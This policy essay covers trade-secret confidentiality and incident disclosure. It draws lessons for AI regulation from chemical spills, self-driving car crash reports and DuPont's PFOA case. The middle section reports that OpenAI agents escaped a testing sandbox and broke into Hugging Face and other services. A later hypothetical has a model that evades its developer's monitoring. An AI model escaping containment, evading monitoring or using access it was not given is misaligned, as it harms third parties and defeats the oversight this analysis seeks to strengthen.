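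Under both laws, the clinician decides whether the emergency is real. If the company could dispute that decision, it would have a reason to do so while the patient got worse. The clinician has little use for an industrial formula, and the company can still get a signed confidentiality agreement later and sue if the clinician misuses the chemical's name.

However, neither rule gives the same immediate right to firefighters or water company chemists, the people who were waiting in Ohio and West Virginia. The 2016 amendments to TSCA partly fixed this. In an emergency, EPA must now disclose secret chemical information on request to first responders, poison control centers, and state and local health or environmental officials, again with the paperwork to follow if necessary. But EPA can disclose only the information it has, and it had no list of what was on the Ohio site.

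### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are the nearest precedent in AI, because their makers compete closely and keep changing the software. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports for self-driving cars and for driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a serious crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

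NHTSA decided in advance that companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Citing *Argus Leader*, NHTSA tells companies that it will not keep the rest confidential. A company that files after reading this would struggle to make Monsanto's argument that the government had promised secrecy.

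The narrative is often the part of a report that readers need most. For nearly a year, Tesla marked it confidential in every report about its self-driving taxis, although rivals such as Waymo and Zoox published theirs. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to assess its progress, which would harm it financially. By May 2026, Tesla had refiled the reports without the confidentiality claims, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes.

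The narratives included two facts that a bare count of 17 crashes left out. In six of the crashes, another road user had hit a stationary Tesla, which made the company look better. In two others, a remote human operator had taken control of a stuck car and driven it into a fence or a construction barricade. Any company that uses remote operators would want to know that, and it reveals almost nothing about Tesla's software.

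Tesla has been less open about its driver-assistance systems. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with the system engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) again questioned how much the public could learn from redacted federal records.

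Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argued in May 2026 that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever," be confidential. NHTSA left its crash-reporting order unchanged but plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Writing that regulation would be a good time to split the crash narrative into two boxes. One would describe what the car and everyone around it did, and the company would have to publish it. The other would contain the engineering explanation, which the company could ask to keep confidential.

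Waymo publishes its crash narratives but has fought to keep other safety information secret. In January 2022 it sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles after someone requested records from its driverless permit application. Waymo wanted to withhold parts of its answers to the department's safety questions, including some details of past crashes and how it would handle emergencies. The next month, a state court granted a preliminary injunction that kept those passages sealed.

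Some of those answers could well have helped a rival, but the suit treated an emergency plan mainly as a commercial document. Fire crews need to know before a crash how to stop a driverless car and whom to call. A company can put those instructions in a separate public guide without revealing how its software chooses a route.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

Signs of trouble appeared before the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May. In early July, agents also compromised an internal system and caused an outage.

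The public seems to have learned of the intrusion before it learned who was responsible, judging by the SC Media UK headline *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. By July 22, OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models were responsible, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

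A week later, OpenAI disclosed that the incident was larger than first reported. *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026) covered the new disclosure on July 29, and *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the number of additional services at four. OpenAI's technical report also mentions third parties whose publicly exposed login credentials the agents had used. These third parties needed to change their passwords even if no one had broken into their own systems.

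Probably no American AI law required these disclosures. Only California's was in force, and its loss-of-control provision probably didn't apply because no injuries were reported. Its deception provision might have applied if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. That provision excludes tests that provoke deception, but this test was meant to measure hacking, not escape, so OpenAI and the state could reasonably disagree about whether the exclusion covered it.

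Other laws leave gaps too. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. If none of these requirements applies, a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

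OpenAI nevertheless published a detailed account within about a month, including the embarrassing earlier signs, which is more than Freedom or Halliburton did. But OpenAI chose the timing and contents, and another developer might have stayed silent. Merken and Scarcella add that outside researchers have since identified more incidents allegedly involving OpenAI-linked agents, and that Anthropic has reported some Claude models hacking into three companies' systems during tests. Other developers running similar tests therefore had good reason to want an early warning.

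The signs in May and early July would have been the most useful to report, because someone could still have acted on them. NHTSA declined to collect near-miss reports, saying they would add to companies' work. That objection is weaker for AI because only a handful of developers would have to report. A state could require a short confidential notice whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

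### Who should hear what, and when

Suppose a Wexcombe agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's scheduling system. The hospital's security chief needs to know which accounts the agent used and what it changed. Wexcombe's logs contain this information, but they also contain details of how Wexcombe coordinates teams of agents, which is a real trade secret.

The OSHA rule suggests that if the security chief says there is an emergency and asks for the logs, Wexcombe should hand over the relevant part at once and send a confidentiality agreement the next day. The agreement could limit the hospital's use of the logs to its response and any legal claim. It should not stop the hospital from warning patients, hiring investigators or talking to the regulator.

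Releasing confidential details after an AI incident requires two extra precautions. A hacker could pose as the victim's security chief, so Wexcombe should call back on a number it already has or gets from the regulator. This check takes minutes. If the victim is a competitor, it could name an outside security firm to read the most sensitive logs, as long as the firm can start immediately.

Different groups need different parts of the incident report:

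| Who | What they get | When | What the developer may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected third parties | Which of their systems and accounts the model touched, what to look for, which passwords to change, and a contact who can answer questions | Within hours, before the developer knows the cause | Model design and details of other victims |
| Regulator | Everything above for all victims, plus the model involved, which safeguards were off, and whether the model is contained | First notice within 24 hours; full report by the legal deadline | Model weights |
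| Makers of any faulty software | Enough detail to reproduce and fix the flaw | As soon as the developer finds it | The purpose and results of the test |
| Other developers | The kind of failure and how to check for it | Within days, through the regulator | The developer's name, if not yet public, and steps an attacker could copy |
| Public | What happened, who was harmed, whether it is over, and what people should do | A short notice within five working days; a full account after the fix | Personal details, trade secrets and steps an attacker could copy |

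Affected third parties should be told first because they can limit the damage and may not know they are victims. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog, so JFrog and its other customers also needed to act. A regulator could be told an hour later without much harm.

The regulator should be able to delay the public notice if the notice itself would put people in danger. It should have to renew the delay in writing every week, so that a delay meant to last until the problem is fixed doesn't continue afterward.

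First reports will often be wrong. Over 12 days, Freedom raised its estimate of the leak from about 1,000 gallons to 10,000, and OpenAI's list of affected services grew after its first announcement. A developer that fears punishment for every early error will wait to report until it is certain. The law should let it mark facts as provisional, require it to correct errors as soon as it learns of them, and penalize only errors it knew about or should have caught. The final public account should also list when the developer told each group, so that the public could see a 12-day silence.

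Companies can do some of the work before an incident. After the West Virginia spill, the Chemical Safety Board advised owners of chemical tanks to give nearby water companies details of what they store. An AI developer could likewise keep a short file for each powerful internal model that lists its tools and permissions, how to cut off its access, and who is on call. With the file ready, the developer won't have to argue about confidentiality during an emergency.

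### What a yearly summary can show

California's yearly reports on critical safety incidents, which start in 2027, must be anonymized and aggregated and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

Legislators can use a summary to see which kinds of failure are happening and whether developers are reporting at all, and engineers can use it as a list of problems to check for. It won't show much about trends, because the numbers will be so small. Suppose the true average stays at three incidents a year. By chance alone, about one year in five would have at most one incident, and nearly as many would have five or more. A legislator who saw the count rise from one to five would probably conclude that AI had become more dangerous, even though the true average hadn't changed.

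The count also depends on how closely developers monitor for incidents. Consumer Reports notes that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another only when federal investigators called after a month. If Wexcombe monitors its agents closely and reports four incidents, while a rival barely monitors its own and reports none, the rival will look safer in the summary because of its neglect. Stating how each incident was discovered would help readers notice this.

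A count of zero would be the hardest to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed, or that the events didn't meet the definition. California's first report could leave out the Hugging Face break-in, one of the most widely reported AI incidents of 2026, because it might not meet the definition. The state could add a separate count of voluntary reports and near misses.

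Anonymity will often fail. A sentence such as "agents escaped a hacking test and broke into a company that hosts AI models" identifies OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. If the state makes the sentence vague enough to protect the developer, engineers elsewhere can't use it. When a developer has already acknowledged an incident, the state should name the developer and link to its account. For each other incident, it could publish a paragraph giving the type of model, the safeguard that failed, how long the failure lasted and whether the developer has fixed it. Tesla's 17 narratives were far more informative than the total, though most were only two or three sentences long.

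The three states' summaries could also mislead readers who combine them. A developer that operates in all three states may report the same incident to each, and because the summaries are anonymous, readers couldn't tell whether they described one incident or three. The states could prevent this by giving each incident a shared number that doesn't identify the company.

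## Detecting and deterring abuse of confidentiality

A yearly summary can include only the incidents that developers report. If a company does not report a dangerous finding, the regulator has no document or redaction to examine. Someone else has to supply the evidence, but the company usually controls most of it. DuPont kept findings about one of its chemicals from EPA for nearly 20 years, and the agency learned of them through a lawsuit over a farmer's dead cattle.

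### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From 1951 DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that doesn't break down in nature and builds up in human blood, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, warned that PFOA had caused birth defects in rats. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers and found that PFOA could pass from mother to fetus. Two of the babies had eye defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell EPA, although TSCA requires companies to report information about substantial risks immediately.

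In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in local tap water. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents to reconstruct what the company did next. Executives could stop using the chemical, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They carried on and more than doubled production. By 1991 the water in one district contained PFOA at three times the level DuPont considered safe.

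The farmer, Wilbur Tennant, hired Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont refused to hand over its documents on PFOA until a court ordered it to in 2000. According to Rich (2016), the company then sent more than 110,000 unsorted pages. Bilott read them and sent the evidence to the EPA in March 2001. A federal court refused DuPont's request to stop him from giving the government this information. An independent science panel later found a probable link between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

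In 1997, EPA had already asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a waste permit, but DuPont's reply omitted the 1981 blood results. That omission gave EPA a separate violation to charge. An AI regulator could create the same kind of liability by asking each developer every year, in writing, whether it knows of any unreported test result or control failure.

### Why DuPont paid $10 million instead of $184 million

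EPA (2004) announced a complaint against DuPont and said it could seek up to $27,500 for each day the company had withheld information. A settlement memo that EPA (2013) posted online lists a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for withholding the blood results alone. DuPont settled all eight counts without having to admit liability, paying $10.25 million and agreeing to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. Rich calculates that it came to less than 2 percent of DuPont's profits on PFOA that year.

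The memo explains why EPA settled for so little. A judge might have decided that the missing blood results had not directly disrupted the agency's work. EPA's own penalty policy would then have divided the maximum by 30, leaving $6.1 million. DuPont could also have argued that a five-year time limit ruled out most of the daily penalties. If that argument had succeeded, the maximum would have fallen to $16.6 million.

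The count about drinking water was even weaker because of an amnesty. In 1991, EPA invited companies to report old findings in return for reduced penalties. DuPont's lawyers argued that this program excused the company from reporting anything it had learned before 1992, according to Environmental News Network's *DuPont Rebuts Charges it Failed to Notify Regulators about Chemical Spills*. EPA disagreed, but the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the paperwork.

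Companies sent EPA about 11,000 reports under the amnesty, roughly four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. A state could offer AI developers a similar amnesty when its law takes effect, but it should specify which findings the amnesty covers and when it ends. The law should also start any time limit on penalties when the regulator learns of the violation, so that a company gains nothing by hiding it longer.

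The 2005 penalty may have influenced other companies, since EPA says it received significantly more risk reports after it filed the complaint. But EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company* (2010) records another settlement with DuPont in December 2010. The Center for Public Integrity reports that DuPont paid $3.3 million, again for failing to report possible health risks.

### Hidden findings and exaggerated secrecy claims

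DuPont's main offense was failing to report what it knew. Even a perfect review of confidentiality claims would have missed the blood results, because DuPont never filed them. Confidentiality claims played only a small part in the case. In late 2004 and early 2005, DuPont gave EPA 41 boxes of documents, including three rat studies from 1997 that EPA said the company should have reported. DuPont claimed the names of the chemicals in those studies as CBI.

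An exaggerated confidentiality claim is easier to correct because the regulator can read the passage, reject the claim and have the text published. Routine review should catch most of these cases.

A regulator needs sources outside a company's filings to find something the company never reported. Employees, auditors, or a cloud provider that helped contain an escaped model may know about it. Court files are another source, but companies often settle lawsuits on condition that the other side keeps quiet. A legislature can void any settlement term that stops someone from giving safety evidence to the regulator.

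### What a $1 million fine deters

Suppose Wexcombe, an AI company, discovers that its new model can evade the company's monitoring. Reporting this would delay the release and cost $20 million, and Wexcombe thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone will find out if it says nothing. If the maximum fine is $1 million, hiding the finding has an expected cost of $100,000. A fine alone would have to reach $200 million to deter Wexcombe, the $20 million saving divided by the one in ten chance. If the fine came five years later and Wexcombe could earn 10 percent a year on its money, it would have to be about $322 million.

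DuPont's real choice was similar. Shapira and Zingales calculate that the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 money. DuPont eventually faced more than $1 billion in fines, settlements and related costs, but most of these came so late that the total was worth only about $100 million in 1984. The incinerator would therefore have saved shareholders money only if the chance of being caught was above 19 percent. Shapira and Zingales doubt that executives thought it was that high. They leave out damage to the company's reputation, which they argue is usually small when the victims are neighbors rather than customers or investors.

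The table shows what Wexcombe should expect to pay under different penalties, ignoring delay.

| Penalty | Expected cost at a 10% chance of discovery | Expected cost at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Repay the $20 million gain, plus $1 million | $2.1 million | $10.5 million |
| $100,000 a day for 400 days | $4 million | $20 million |
| Repay the gain, plus the daily penalty | $6 million | $30 million |
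| $200 million fine | $20 million | $100 million |

A $1 million fine would not deter Wexcombe even if discovery were certain. But if a state can raise the chance of discovery to one in two, repayment plus a daily penalty would cost Wexcombe more than it stood to gain, so the state would not need a $200 million fine.

Raising the chance of discovery also has fewer side effects than raising penalties. Shapira and Zingales warn that larger penalties give companies more reason to hide evidence. Once DuPont realized how serious its legal problem was, one of its lawyers held workshops on how to avoid creating a paper trail. An AI developer facing a huge fine might likewise stop running tests that could produce a bad result. Judges also hesitate to impose penalties that look out of proportion, and a company can't pay more than it is worth.

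Daily penalties give a company that has already broken the law a reason to confess, because each further day of silence adds to what it owes. They work only if the statute clearly counts each day toward the penalty, and DuPont was ready to dispute that the statute in its case did so.

Personal certification targets the individuals who decide what to disclose. A senior executive would sign a statement each year that the company had reported everything the law requires, and would face a personal fine for signing it without a proper inquiry. The inquiry matters because bad news may not reach senior executives. The memo on DuPont's 1984 meeting left out key details about PFOA and recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. The executive should have to collect signed answers from the people who run the tests. Certification deters less when violations take decades to discover.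 By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention to PFOA, 19 of the 29 people who had been DuPont directors in 1984 had died or retired.

Removing confidentiality is a weak punishment for a false claim if it applies only to the passage the company had no right to hide. A stronger rule would also require the company to justify all its redactions in advance for the next two years. The regulator shouldn't publish the company's genuine secrets as a punishment, because that could expose suppliers and help attackers, and the company might sue the government for taking its property.

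### Penalties under the state laws

*Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois raise the limit to $3 million after the first violation.

The total penalty depends heavily on how courts count violations. If Wexcombe hid ten reportable findings and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million in California and could reach $28 million in New York or Illinois. With a one in ten chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be $1 million in California and up to $2.8 million in New York or Illinois, still far below the $20 million gain.

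There has been little enforcement to learn from because only California's law is in force. On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and the unit is still hiring. DIGIT, the state's AI office, can also impose penalties for some disclosure violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

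Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits should help from 2028, though they may not cover incident reporting. Until then, the states will depend heavily on employees to report violations.

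### Which employees the laws protect

Many scientists, lawyers and managers at DuPont knew about PFOA, and some objected internally, but the company carried on. Shapira and Zingales think internal complaints rarely work when a company profits from the problem, and they propose paying people who report pollution to the government. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 percent or more of what it recovers. That approach would do little under current state AI laws, because 15 percent of a $1 million penalty is $150,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. Rewards would work better alongside larger penalties.

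SB 53 protects "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent protected reports. These employees can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* (2025) lists the attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers as recipients. An employee who wants to warn the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, would be safer also telling the attorney general.

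Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the employee gets monthly updates on the investigation and that officers and directors get quarterly summaries. Those summaries would make it hard for directors to claim they didn't know. An employee who suffers retaliation can seek a court order and attorney's fees, and the burden of proof can shift to the employer.

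Critics think SB 53 protects too few whistleblowers. The Assembly amended the bill extensively on September 5, 2025 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), less than four weeks before the governor signed it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had sought. The final definition leaves out contractors and employees whose jobs don't involve safety. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed to run on its contractor platforms, few if any of the contractors who might have noticed would have qualified for protection.

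Defenders of SB 53 can reply that California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency. SB 53 adds protection for reporting dangers that may not break any law, and limits that added protection to the people best able to judge them. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also credits SB 53 with recognizing the need for a secure reporting channel and requiring companies to post employees' rights.

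This reply is only partly convincing. An engineer who works on the chatbot may be the first to see that a filter is off, and can't always tell whether that breaks a law. A mistaken report to an official does little harm, because the official can investigate before acting.

Illinois's SB 315 also protects only certain employees, but the gap there is smaller because the state's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's general law goes further by also covering former employees and many independent contractors, an approach California could copy.

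### Giving a trade secret to an official

An employee may be unable to explain a violation without revealing a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act therefore gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal, and it applies to contractors and consultants as well as employees. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of a confidentiality agreement can't recover extra damages or attorney's fees from that worker in a federal trade secret case.

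Suppose a Wexcombe engineer believes the company's published test result is misleading because it conceals a flaw in the car-repair method. The engineer can describe the method confidentially to the attorney general. The immunity would not cover posting it online, sending it to a journalist, or giving it to an outside evaluator such as METR. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files the engineer has no permission to open.

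The immunity may not prevent a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken its documents and given them to a lawyer. A federal judge let the case continue because it was too early to tell whether the employee had used the documents only to report wrongdoing. An engineer is therefore safer seeing a lawyer first and disclosing only what the official needs.

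The federal immunity also covers only reports of suspected violations of law, while SB 53 protects reports of dangers that may not break any law. If a safety researcher reveals a trade secret to explain such a danger, SB 53 would protect them from dismissal, but they might still face a trade secret claim. California could extend immunity to these disclosures under its own trade secret law, but only Congress can change federal law.

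### Warning signs

A regulator can look for signs of abuse without waiting for a whistleblower. Each sign may have an innocent explanation, so it justifies a closer look rather than a penalty.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket claims | Measure how much of each document the company removed, and look for whole missing pages | The section describes only a secret technique |
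| Identical justifications | Compare the wording across filings | The same secret appears in several documents |
| Claims on public facts | Search the company's papers, patents, job advertisements and court filings | The public version is only a rumor |
| Redactions concentrated on bad results | Compare how often the company redacts good and bad results | Bad results may reveal weaknesses that attackers could use |
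| A safety limit that changes after a bad result | Compare the date of the change with the dates of the tests | New research supports the change |

DuPont showed the last sign. For years its internal limit for PFOA in drinking water was one part per billion. When the company learned that Bilott was preparing a second lawsuit, it said it would reconsider the limit, and a team of DuPont and state scientists then set a new one of 150 parts per billion. The state AI laws make a similar change easier to spot because they require large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks.

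Only someone with the full record can check whether redactions are concentrated on bad results. Suppose Wexcombe reports 40 test results, of which 10 are bad, and redacts eight of the bad ones and three of the 30 good ones as trade secrets. If bad results were no more likely to contain secrets than good ones, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The regulator should exclude redactions made for security reasons from this comparison, since those may fall on bad results for a good reason, and then read the eight passages.

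A company that knows what the regulator looks for can avoid some of these signs. Wexcombe could use its chatbot to reword identical justifications in seconds. Redacting good and bad results at similar rates would be harder, because Wexcombe would have to publish more of its bad results or hide good ones that it wants customers to see.
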